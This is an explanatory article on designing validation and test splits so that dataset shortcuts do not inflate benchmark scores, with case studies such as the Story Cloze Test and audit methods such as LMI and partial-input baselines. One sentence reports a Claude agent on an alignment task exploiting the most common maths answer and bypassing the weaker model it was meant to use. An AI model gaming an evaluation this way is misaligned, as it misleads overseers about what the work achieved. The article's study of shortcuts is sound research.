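# Designing validation and test splits so that shortcuts do not inflate benchmark scores

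## How a shortcut in one split raises the score on another

A benchmark is a collection of items with known answers, such as exam questions or pairs of sentences, that researchers use to compare systems. People read the score as a measure of a skill such as reading comprehension or common sense. Benchmark builders usually shuffle the items and divide them into training, validation and test splits, so that they can score a system on items it has not seen before. This exposes a system that only memorised its training items, but not one that relies on a quirk running through the whole collection, because shuffling spreads the quirk evenly across all three splits.

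### What the three sets are for

The developer fits the model's parameters on the training set. In the next step, called model selection, the developer compares candidates on the validation set and keeps the one that scores best. The candidates may differ in settings, prompts or overall method, or they may be checkpoints (copies of one model saved at different stages of training). The developer then uses the test set to estimate how well the chosen system will do on new items.

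Whether a dataset is a test set depends on how people have used it, not on its file name. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial for biomedical and applied researchers, counts any data that guided a choice as development data and reserves "test" for data that played no part in development. It also warns that a stable estimate can still measure the wrong thing. If recordings from one patient are on both sides of a split, a researcher can reshuffle and repeat the experiment many times and get similar scores, but none of those scores will measure how well the model does on a new patient.

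### Shortcuts, give-away phrases and matched splits

A shortcut is a pattern in a dataset that lets a model predict the right answer without the skill the dataset is meant to test. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes shortcuts as correlations in the training data that may not hold at test time. When the correlation does hold at test time, the benchmark score is harder to judge because it shows no sign of the problem.

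Many shortcuts in text are give-away phrases, which are words or word sequences that occur much more often with one label (one of the possible answers) than with the others. In an invented dataset of 4,000 claims, half true and half false, the writers often made a claim false by adding "never". The word occurs in 200 claims, 160 of which are false. If the dataset is divided at random into two halves, each half receives about 100 of the "never" claims, and about 80 of those are false. In roughly nineteen out of twenty random divisions, between 74% and 86% of the "never" claims in a half are false. With a bigger dataset, the two halves would be even more alike. The result is a matched split, in which phrases and labels have the same relationship in every part.

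Suppose a rule based on a phrase applies to a share *c* of the items and is right on a share *q* of those. If the system guesses among *k* equally likely answers on the rest, its expected score is *cq* + (1 − *c*)/*k*. In the invented dataset, answering "false" whenever "never" appears gives 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 51.5%. That is only 1.5 percentage points above chance, but a statistical model can combine thousands of such patterns.

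### Three routes to a higher test score

A shortcut raises a test score most directly through training. The model learns from items in which "never" goes with "false", and it scores higher on the test set because the same association holds there.

Model selection can also inflate the test score, even if nobody set out to train on the phrase. Suppose two candidate models are equally good at judging the claims by their content, but one leans towards "false" when a claim contains "never". If "never" is more common in false claims in both splits, that model scores slightly higher on the validation set, so the developer keeps it. It then scores higher on the test set too, even though the developer didn't look at the test data when choosing it.

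This differs from the more familiar worry about selection, in which a developer consults one validation set so often that the chosen model suits only those items. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) formalizes that worry for an automated research agent that repeatedly trains a model, receives feedback from the validation set and revises its training script. The danger there is a gap between the loss on the validation items and the true risk, which is the average loss over the distribution the items came from. A shortcut opens no such gap because the phrase is part of the distribution. Exploiting it lowers the true risk along with the validation loss, so a fresh test set from the same source will also show the improvement.

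The remaining route is the prompt, the text a user places before each item for a language model to read. A prompt holds instructions and often a few worked examples with their answers, from which the model can learn a task without any change to its parameters. Developers also tune prompts. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) defines prompt optimisation as a search for the token sequence that minimises a loss for a given model, and counts manual tuning, automated search and the choice of worked examples as forms of it. Any of these can introduce a shortcut into the prompt. A person who reads validation errors may add "be suspicious of absolute words", and a search program can produce the same line without anyone intending it.

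*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, lists pairings of particular words with particular labels among the shortcuts that models learn from worked examples. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) demonstrates a different shortcut with a task about whether a bet was worth taking. In the worked examples, every bet with a positive expected value had won and every bet with a negative one had lost, so a model could answer correctly by checking whether the bet had won. This pattern did not hold in the scored items. Smaller models answered more or less at random, while larger ones followed the pattern and were consistently wrong. If the scored items had shared the pattern, the larger models would have scored high for the same behaviour.

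Automated search can find shortcuts on a larger scale. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examined 17 optimisation runs that returned an edited prompt. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation items and 5.2 on held-out test items. Nothing suggests that shortcuts produced these particular gains, but when validation and test items come from one shuffle, the test gain includes the effect of any shortcut the search found. Subtracting the 2.7-point difference as overfitting therefore does not guarantee that the remaining gain is real improvement. A search may also write memorised answers into the prompt. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) checks for this by using separate topics for tuning and testing. A phrase rule is harder to notice because it keeps working on new items, where memorised answers are useless.

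Agents that design whole methods can find shortcuts too. Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, and scored the methods on a held-out test set. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, one agent noticed that the most common answer on maths tasks was usually correct, and bypassed the weaker model entirely.

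Selection and prompting matter most for the way people now use benchmarks. People evaluating a large language model typically take a finished one and never touch the benchmark's training set, which may not even exist. But someone still chose the prompt, the worked examples and perhaps the model itself by looking at scores on labelled items from the same collection, and each of those choices can introduce reliance on the dataset's quirks.

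### The Story Cloze Test, 2016 to 2018

The Story Cloze Test no longer challenges AI systems, but it is still a good case to study because its builders were careful and several groups later analyzed it in detail. *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) presented it as a measure of common sense about everyday events. A system reads four sentences of a story and picks the better of two endings. In one example, Karen goes to an exhilarating concert with her new roommate. The right ending has the two becoming good friends, and the wrong one is "Karen hated her roommate."

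Crowd workers wrote a right and a wrong ending for each of 13,500 stories. Both endings had to include a character from the story and make sense when read alone. The same worker wrote both, so differences in style between writers could not reveal the answer. Three more workers then rated each completed story, and the builders kept only the cases where all three agreed about both endings. They divided the remaining 3,742 at random into a validation set and a test set of 1,871 each. Their best model scored 58.5% on the test set, compared with 51.3% for always picking the first ending and 100% for people. The builders wrote that a model that performed well would be "demonstrating some level of deeper story understanding".

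The separate training set held only complete stories with their correct endings, so these early models had never seen a wrong ending. In 2017 several teams got better results by ignoring the training stories and training on the validation set. Some of them then removed the stories from the input and gave their models only the endings.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a linear classifier on only the endings, using sentence length and short sequences of words and characters. It chose the right ending in 72.4% of the test cases. Their language model, which read the stories, scored 67.7%, and combining the two gave 75.2%, the best result in that year's competition. Cai, Tu and Gimpel (2017), in *Pay Attention to the Ending*, got 74.7% from a neural network that read everything and 72.5% from one that saw only the endings,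 so reading the four-sentence story added about two points. Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, trained an endings-only classifier on the validation set and scored 71.5% on the test set. These endings-only models are partial-input baselines, which are models that see only part of each item.

The cause was the task the workers were given. A right ending only has to continue the story, but a wrong one has to fit the story badly while still making sense on its own, and people use the same few methods to write one. They negate the expected outcome, so "not", "never" and "n't" appear often in wrong endings. They also make the mood negative, which explains "hated". Wrong endings start with a proper name more often than right endings, which more often start with a pronoun. Wrong endings are also slightly shorter, at 8.47 words against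 8.75 by Schwartz and colleagues' count. Sharma and colleagues found "pizza" common in wrong endings and suspected that writers who needed a wrong object used the first one that came to mind. Having one person write both endings didn't prevent these differences, because the same person writes differently when given a different task.

Cai and colleagues measured how well single rules perform on the test set. The last column below shows the result of the earlier formula, assuming guesses wherever a rule does not apply.

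| Rule for choosing an ending | Share of cases where it applies | Test accuracy | Implied accuracy where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| More positive sentiment | 65.9% | 58.7% | 63% |
| Fewer negation words | 20.7% | 55.4% | 76% |
| Longer ending | 100% | 53.2% | 53% |

None of these comes near 72% alone, and the trained classifiers reached it by combining many weak signals. Some of the signal is also better described as knowledge than as style. When Cai and colleagues gave a person 100 pairs of endings without the stories, the person picked correctly 78 times, partly because some endings are implausible in almost any story, such as one in which an optometrist hands out comfortable sneakers. A reader can rule out such endings with some common sense and without reading the story, although the test was meant to measure understanding of the story.

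*A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl, 2018) shows the effect of matching validation and test sets. A network given only the story endings scored 60.8% on the test set when it was trained on the training stories, with sentences from other stories as wrong endings. The same network scored 72.6% when it was trained on the much smaller validation set. The validation set came from the same shuffled pool as the test set, so it contained the habits of people writing wrong endings on request, which the larger training set lacked.

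In *LSDSem 2017 Shared Task*, the competition's organisers, Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues (2017), thought it unclear whether the endings-only result came from how this particular test set was made or from something general about how stories end, and it took new data to find out.

### Version 1.5

Sharma and colleagues collected 5,000 new stories. Workers now wrote each wrong ending by editing the real one until the story stopped making sense, instead of inventing an ending. The edited sentence had to stand on its own and stay within three words of the original length, and workers could not simply insert "not". After another round of human checking, version 1.5 had 1,571 stories in each of its validation and test sets.

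The endings-only model, which was not given the story, scored 64.4% on the new test set, down from 71.5%. The best earlier system, which University of Illinois researchers had built to follow events, sentiment and topic through a story, fell from 77.6% to 60.8%, below the endings-only model.

What these figures mean depends on each model's training data. Both version 1.0 scores came from models trained on the version 1.0 validation set, but Sharma and colleagues do not state the training data for the version 1.5 scores. If they reused the old models, 64.4% measures how well shortcuts learned from version 1.0 still work on the new endings, and part of the drop in the Illinois system's score may reflect only a change in how people produced the wrong endings. If they retrained on the new validation set, 64.4% measures patterns shared by the new validation and test sets, which means the new data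 has shortcuts of its own. The later paper *Story Ending Prediction by Transferable BERT* (2019) was more explicit, reporting that it trained on the version 1.0 test set and treated version 1.5 as the real test.

The figure is also less certain than it looks. The conference slides for *Tackling the Biases in the Story Cloze Test Endings* (Sharma, Allen and colleagues, 2018) list the same model at 55.8% on version 1.5, with no explanation for the difference. Random guessing on 1,571 two-way choices gives a score with a standard error of about 1.3 points, so even the lower figure is clearly better than chance.

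If the printed 64.4% is correct, the endings still revealed a lot about the answers. A system would get that score if it knew the answer to 29% of the cases and guessed at random on the rest. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to hidden patterns that their redesign had missed. The floor for scores on version 1.5 is therefore 64%, not 50%, and a score of 60.8% is no evidence that a system reads the story. The floor does not prove that a higher-scoring system relies on the endings. The slides also report early results for GPT, OpenAI's first pretrained language model, which scored 86.5% on the old test and 81.06% on the new one, a far smaller drop than the Illinois system's. By November 2025, the top entry on the competition page, ROCNLP's *The Story Cloze Test*, stood at 93.4%.

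Newer benchmarks have the same weakness. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on the answer options alone reached 87% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark with four options per item. Such models reached 51% on MMMU Pro, which asks questions about images and has ten options per item, without seeing the image or the question.

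Rewriting the data, as Sharma and colleagues did, is expensive and may leave patterns behind, so builders also change how they divide the data or what they include in each set. They can hold out a phrase, template, author or source by putting all the items that share it in a single split. They can balance the test set so that each known give-away phrase occurs equally often with every label. They can remove test items that a system could answer through the shortcut alone. Or they can reverse the shortcut by building a test set in which the phrase points to a different answer than it did in training.

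## Finding the phrases that give the answer away

Benchmark builders have to find a shortcut before they can hold it out, balance it, remove it or reverse it. An audit usually starts by counting how often each phrase occurs with each label. The auditor then trains a model on only part of each item, which can reveal patterns that nobody thought to count. Finally, the auditor scores each item individually to see whether a model can answer it using a shortcut.

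Much of this method comes from work on natural language inference. In this task, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains about 570,000 such pairs. Crowd workers read an image caption as the premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label, so they fell into habits similar to those of the people who wrote the Story Cloze endings.

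### Counting phrases against labels

The simplest statistic is p(l|w), the share of a phrase's occurrences that come with a given label:

p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) lists words that give away the label in SNLI. "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. The captions mostly describe people doing things, so a crowd worker can contradict almost any of them by writing that the people are sleeping.

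If the auditor sorts by p(l|w) alone, rare words fill the top of the list, because a word that occurs once has a perfect correlation with some label. Poliak and colleagues dropped words seen fewer than five times and ranked the others by frequency. Local mutual information (LMI) builds frequency into the statistic itself:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l|w) / p(l) )

Here p(w, l) is the number of times the phrase occurs with the label, divided by the total number of phrase occurrences in the dataset, and p(l) is the label's overall share. The logarithm is zero if the phrase carries no information about the label and grows as the phrase becomes more skewed toward it. The first factor scales the result by how common the pairing is.

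Suppose a dataset has 10,000 phrase occurrences and three equally common labels. One phrase occurs 50 times, 45 of them with the same label, so its local mutual information (LMI) with that label is 0.0045 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.333), or about 0.0045. Another phrase occurs twice, both times with that label. Its correlation is perfect, but its LMI is only 0.0002 × ln(3), or about 0.0002.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, ranked the two-word phrases in FEVER this way. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which a system decides whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little information. These are some of the phrases that rank highest for REFUTES:

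| Phrase | LMI in training (millionths) | p(REFUTES\|phrase) in training | p(REFUTES\|phrase) in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| yet to | 721 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| does not | 680 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| refused to | 638 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| failed to | 613 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| to be | 438 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Annotators made the false claims by altering existing ones, and negation was an easy way to do it. "To be" appears with REFUTES only half the time in training but ranks this high because it is so common. The last column shows that the phrases predict the label in the development set (FEVER's public validation set) about as well as in training, so a model that learns them scores higher there.

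LMI ranks phrases but doesn't measure how many questions a phrase could be used to answer. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) defines three quantities that do, for multiple-choice questions. The paper studies the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), which presents a claim and a reason and asks which of two warrants, or background assumptions, connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, the reason is that people can choose not to use it, and the system has to decide whether other search engines redirect to Google.

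- **Applicability** is the number of items in which the phrase occurs in one warrant but not in the other.
- **Productivity** is the share of those items in which the warrant with the phrase is the right one.
- **Coverage** is applicability divided by the total number of items.

Coverage and productivity are the *c* and *q* of the earlier formula for a rule based on a phrase. The strongest single word in ARCT was "not". The last column of this table applies the formula to Niven and Kao's figures:

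| Part of ARCT | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Expected score of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 60% |
| Validation | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55% |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 52% |

Over the whole dataset, productivity is 0.61 and the rule appears to score seven points above chance. In the test set, it scores less than two points above chance. An auditor who pools the splits before counting would therefore attribute far more of the test scores to "not" than it can explain.

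Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, count a feature only if it occurs in both the training and the test data, and they lower its score when its labels are distributed differently in the two. Besides words, their features include negation of any form, spelling mistakes, sentiment, tense, named entities and word overlap between the premise and hypothesis.

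### False alarms

Because a dataset has thousands of phrases, some will coincide with a label by chance. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) examined LCQMC, a Chinese dataset for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They flagged every word that occurred at least three times and appeared with one label at least 80% of the time. Of the 58,230 words, 15,866 met both criteria, and 41% of the training items contained at least one of them.

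Many of those flags are probably due to chance. If the two labels are equally common, a word with no connection to the answer has a 25% chance of meeting the threshold when it occurs three times. When it occurs five times, the chance is 37.5%, because only four of the five occurrences need to share a label.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced such cut-offs with a significance test:

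z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

In this formula p̂ is the observed p(l|w), *n* is the number of times the phrase occurs, and p₀ is the share expected if the phrase had no connection to the label, which is one third in SNLI. The phrase from the LMI example that appears with one label 45 times out of 50 gets a z of 8.5. The phrase seen twice gets 2.0. The test relies on an approximation that fails for small counts, so this second score should not be treated as significant, although many people would accept it. If a phrase is unrelated to the label and occurs twice, both occurrences will have a given label one time in nine.

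Testing many words also produces false positives. SNLI has a vocabulary of 28,000 words, so at a significance level of 0.01, about 280 unrelated words would pass for each label by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided 0.01 by 28,000, the Bonferroni correction, which raises the threshold to a z of about 5. To pass, a word seen 50 times must appear with one label about 66% of the time, while a word seen 10,000 times needs only 36%. A word that always appears with the same label must occur about 14 times to pass.

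Even with this strict bar, Gardner and colleagues found many more suspect words in SNLI than earlier lists had. The words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which would not rank near the top by p(l|w). To see whether models learn such mild patterns, they tested a model trained on SNLI by giving it single words as input. On average, the model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the figure may not hold for whole sentences.

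A large dataset will produce more flags than a small one made in the same way, because the skew needed for significance shrinks as items are added while the writers' habits stay the same. The number of significant phrases is therefore a poor measure of how much a score is inflated. The z-statistic helps rule out chance patterns, and coverage and productivity then show which of the remaining phrases are common and skewed enough to move a score. Counting again on items not used to find the phrases, as Schuster and colleagues did with FEVER's development set, also helps because a chance pattern is unlikely to appear twice.

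Someone still has to read the list, because not every phrase on it is a harmful shortcut. Gardner and colleagues argue that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding, so they would treat the link between "amazing" and positive film reviews as spurious. But they grant that exploiting the word is useful for sorting real reviews, so a builder who wants to measure how well a system does that has good reason to keep the link. They also found harmless cases in their own results. In a task about which word a prepositional phrase belongs to, "of" after "have" nearly determines the answer, because English grammar rarely allows the alternative.

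### Training a model on part of the input

Counting finds only the features the auditor chose to count, so a partial-input baseline is useful for searching more widely. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure in four steps: choose which part of the input to keep, strip everything else from the training and test items, train a new model from scratch on the stripped training items, and score it on the stripped test items. The auditor then compares that score with the score for always giving the most common label.

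Poliak and colleagues trained models on only the hypotheses from ten inference datasets, and on six of them the models beat always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, the model scored 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for guessing. Schuster and colleagues trained the language model BERT on FEVER claims without the evidence. It scored 61.7%, compared with a baseline of 33.3%, and was about eight points behind a leading system that used the evidence.

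These baselines can detect patterns that word counts miss. Poliak and colleagues found few give-away words in FN+, a dataset made by replacing single words in a sentence with supposed paraphrases, yet their model still beat always guessing the most common label by 3.6 points. They read a sample of its predictions and found that grammar was the likely reason. Bad substitutes often made the sentence ungrammatical, and the model had apparently learned to use this as a cue. In the sample, 88% of the hypotheses it correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed.

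Baselines also combine patterns that are individually weak. SWAG, a benchmark about what happens next in a scene, did not stand out when Huang and Zhu ranked datasets by their five strongest features, but it was one of the weakest datasets in their tests without the premise. It had more suspect features than the other nine datasets combined, and the top five showed only a small part of the problem.

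Training the baseline on the stripped items matters because a model trained on complete items has not learned to get the most out of the part that remains. Huang and Zhu trained BERT on complete SNLI items and removed the premises only at test time, and it scored 45.7%. Feng and colleagues trained BERT on hypotheses alone, and it scored 70.1%.

Prompting a large language model with only part of the input can also understate how much that part gives away. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 23% on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro when prompted with only the answer options, and 41% after fine-tuning on them. Chance is 10%.

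Benchmarks written by a language model need this check at least as much as those written by people. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. Hypothesis-only BERT classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the machine-written hypotheses, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. A simple classifier given just ten words scored above 60% on each machine-written set. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

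Those models date from 2023, and newer ones may write with more variety. However, the *Answer Matching* paper found a similar difference in 2025. Its options-only classifier scored 39% on MMLU, which draws on human exams, and 61% on a replication in which a language model wrote all the questions and options.

### What else can produce a high partial-input score

As with the Story Cloze endings, a model that sees only part of the input can get some of its score from knowledge. One dataset that Poliak and colleagues tested contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", which a reader can judge without a premise. Their hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on that dataset, while always choosing the most common label would score 65.4%.

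Schuster and colleagues tried to measure how much of a claim-only classifier's score on FEVER came from outside knowledge and how much from FEVER's own training claims. They trained one classifier with word representations learned from a large body of text, which carry some knowledge of the world, and another with random ones. The first scored 57.3% and the second 54.1%, so outside knowledge added about three points and the rest came from the training claims.

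Shortcuts are harder to separate from sound reasoning in models that reason before they answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve language models only the answer options from three benchmarks. GPT-5 chose correctly on 55.7% of the grade-school science questions in ARC. The researchers then read the reasoning that three other models wrote on ARC. Some of it relied on shallow tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to work out the missing question. Their guesses at the question matched the real one 83% of the time when they answered correctly and 9% of the time when they answered wrongly.

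Working out a question from its four options takes some of the knowledge the question was meant to test, so scores above chance do not come from shortcuts alone. The models' written reasoning passed three standard checks, but it is still imperfect evidence of how they reached their answers. The models may also have seen some of the questions during training.

A high partial-input score also doesn't show whether models that see the whole item use the shortcut. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs". They took SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had answered correctly and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct, without changing the hypothesis. A model that relied on the hypothesis would keep giving the old answer.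 RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, gave the new answer at least 76% of the time for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% of the time when neutral items became entailments.

Niven and Kao drew a stronger conclusion from ARCT, that partial inputs account for all of BERT's best score of 77%. Their better evidence is that BERT dropped to chance on a rebuilt test set in which the words in the warrants no longer indicated the answer. Their other argument adds up gains from partial inputs. BERT's best run on the warrants alone scored 71%, adding the reason gained four points, and adding the claim gained two. But these are the best of 20 runs on a small dataset, and the medians do not add up in the same way. Adding the reason lowered median accuracy from 67.5% to 57.4%.

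### The Test-set Stress-Test

Many current benchmarks have no training set, so an auditor has nothing obvious to train a baseline on. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, solve this by training on the test set itself. Their Test-set Stress-Test is for benchmarks that ask questions about images or video, and it uses a model that sees only the text:

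1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal groups, called folds.
2. Fine-tune a language model on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B.
3. Score it on the remaining fold. On a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. On a numerical question, it depends on how close the answer is.
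4. Repeat this until every fold has had its turn, so that each question gets a score from a model that never trained on it, and take the average.
5. Score the same model by the same rules without any fine-tuning (its zero-shot score) and subtract the result.

The last step separates what the model already knew from what it learned from the other test questions.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot score | Score after training on the other folds | Gain |
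|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions generated from templates, and the answers follow patterns. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases.

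MMMU's questions cover many subjects, require a lot of knowledge and do not follow templates. Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from MMMU's other folds, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. GPT-4o probably relied on knowledge from pretraining, and balancing the phrases would not prevent that.

Small differences in this table mean little. On MMMU, the gain changes from −0.7 to +5.4 if Brown and colleagues count correct answers instead of averaging probabilities. On CV-Bench, the gain ranged from about 13 to 18 points across reruns with different folds. MMStar shows a gain of 5.4 even though its builders picked questions that seemed to need the image, so a gain of that size is weak evidence of a problem. The gains on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench are well above 5.4.

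An ordinary system would not get these scores, since it never sees the answers to other test questions, but it can learn the same patterns from training data made in the same way. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions they had generated from other scenes using VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

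Brown and colleagues also built a version that needs less compute and trains in seconds. It uses a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, with features designed by hand for each benchmark, such as the average size of each type of object. The forest scored 43.0% on VSI-Bench, compared with 34.0% for always giving the most frequent answer to each type of question. When they put all questions about the same scene into the same fold, the forest's score fell to 38.8%, which cut its lead almost in half.

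VSI-Bench asks several questions about each scene, and the answer to one can help with another. If a question in the training folds reveals the order in which objects appear in a video, a held-out question about the same video becomes easier. Most of the drop was in questions of this kind. The language model's gain fell much less, from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what it had learned applied across scenes. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting both figures.

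Hand-made features can also leak the answer. If a feature uses the held-out question's own answer to look something up, the forest will appear to have found a shortcut. To check, an auditor can scramble the answers in the held-out fold and confirm that none of the fold's features change.

### Scoring each item

A builder can't tell from a benchmark-wide figure which items to fix. For phrase shortcuts, the simplest way to score an item is to take the highest p(l|w) of any phrase in it. The counts behind p(l|w) have to come from other items, because a phrase that occurs only once would otherwise predict its own item's label perfectly.

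The Stress-Test also scores each question while it is held out. A high score means the model could answer the question from the text alone, and subtracting the zero-shot score for that question shows how much of this the model learned from the other questions. Builders can use these scores to decide which questions to remove or rewrite. However, the scores depend heavily on the model. The language model and the random forest flagged largely different questions in VSI-Bench, so a low score from one of them doesn't show that a question is free of shortcuts.

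*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) scores items without training a model. Three language models see only the answer options, choose an answer and guess what the question was. BenchMarker flags the item if the majority answer is right and a judge model finds that the guessed question differs from the real one. The second condition is meant to spare items that the models solved by working out the question. The best judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of the items they checked, compared with 64% for labeling every item sound.

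The annotators judged only whether the two questions matched, so their agreement does not confirm that a flagged item contains a shortcut. The models might have guessed correctly by chance. BenchMarker can also miss patterns that appear only across many items. For example, a model given one counting question cannot detect that "2" is the usual answer in that benchmark.

### Why finding nothing proves little

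Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI that passes both phrase counts and partial-input baselines and is still trivial to solve. They added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis, and the pair determines the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
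| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with each of the three labels, so p(l|w) is always one third, and the code word in either half of an item doesn't reveal the label on its own. But a model that sees both halves can score 100% from the pair of code words, without understanding any of the sentences.

They found a milder case in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier given the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise scored 74.6%, compared with 70.1% for the hypothesis alone. This amounts to solving 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of them, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a boy was crying. People in the captions tend to smile at cameras, so the pair suggested a contradiction.

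A weak baseline can also miss a shortcut. When prompted models saw only the answer options, they did worse on GoldenSwag, another group's corrected subset of HellaSwag, than on the original. The *Answer Matching* paper then fine-tuned a model on the options alone, and it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag, so by this stronger test the correction had made the problem worse.

The −0.7 on MMMU therefore applies only to Qwen2-7B under one training recipe and one scoring rule, and Brown and colleagues describe such results as lower bounds on what a better model could find. An auditor can learn how far to trust a null result by planting a give-away phrase of known strength in a copy of the dataset and rerunning the audit. If the audit misses the planted phrase, it could have missed a real one of the same strength.

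## Holding out whole groups of related examples

Once an audit has identified phrases, templates or sources that predict the answer, a grouped split keeps all the items that share one of them in the same part of the benchmark. For example, if every claim containing "never" is in the training set, a model can still learn to answer "false" when it sees the word, but this does not raise its score on the test set, where the word does not occur. If every such claim is in the test set instead, the model cannot learn the pattern from the training data.

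### Building the groups

The builder starts by choosing a key, which is the property that must not cross from one part to another. The key can be a phrase, a template, the annotator who wrote the item, an entity it mentions, its source or its date. The remaining steps are mechanical:

1. List the values of the key for each item, such as all the give-away phrases it contains.
2. Link every pair of items that share a value.
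3. Collect the items into connected groups. Two items belong to the same group if a chain of links joins them, even if they have no value in common.
4. Shuffle the groups and assign each one, whole, to training, validation or test until the parts are about the right size.
5. Check that no value occurs in two parts, and count the labels in each part.

The third step causes the most trouble. In this invented example, the key is the give-away phrase:

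| Item | Claim | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tower never opened to the public. | never |
| 2 | The singer never toured Asia. | never |
| 3 | The film failed to win an award. | failed to |
| 4 | The team failed to qualify. | failed to |
| 5 | The senator never failed to vote. | never, failed to |
| 6 | The bridge is yet to open. | yet to |

Without item 5, there would be three groups: items 1 and 2, items 3 and 4, and item 6. Item 5 shares a phrase with each of the first four items, so all five form a single group. The only possible split now puts those five on one side and item 6 on the other.

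The same thing happens quickly in real datasets. Suppose there are 100 give-away phrases, and every item that contains two of them counts as a link between those phrases. If the links are random, a standard result about random graphs implies that one group starts to absorb most of the others once there are more than about 50 links. Because real phrases vary in frequency, this happens with even fewer links. A dataset with tens of thousands of items can easily have that many.

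The simplest remedy is to drop item 5, which restores the three groups but removes one claim. If too many items would have to be dropped, the builder can instead cut the weakest links, for example by treating item 5 only as a "never" claim. One "failed to" claim may then be on the wrong side of the split. That does little harm if the phrase is rare or barely predicts the label, but cutting many links gradually brings back the matched split.

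The builder can also choose a coarser key, such as "any negation". All six claims then go into one part, and the other part has to come from claims without negation. This also prevents a shortcut learned from one negation word from working on another. A pretrained language model already represents "not" and "never" as similar words, so a model that learns to associate "not" with false claims in training may do the same with "never" at test time, even if it saw no labelled example of "never".

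### Choosing the key

Baygin and colleagues advise builders to hold out whatever will be new when people use the system. A clinic that monitors the same patients for years can test on new recordings from them, but a clinic that expects new patients has to hold out all recordings from some patients. Researchers developed several of the standard ways to group examples between 2015 and 2019 on systems that are now obsolete, so the score drops they measured are out of date, but the designs are still useful.

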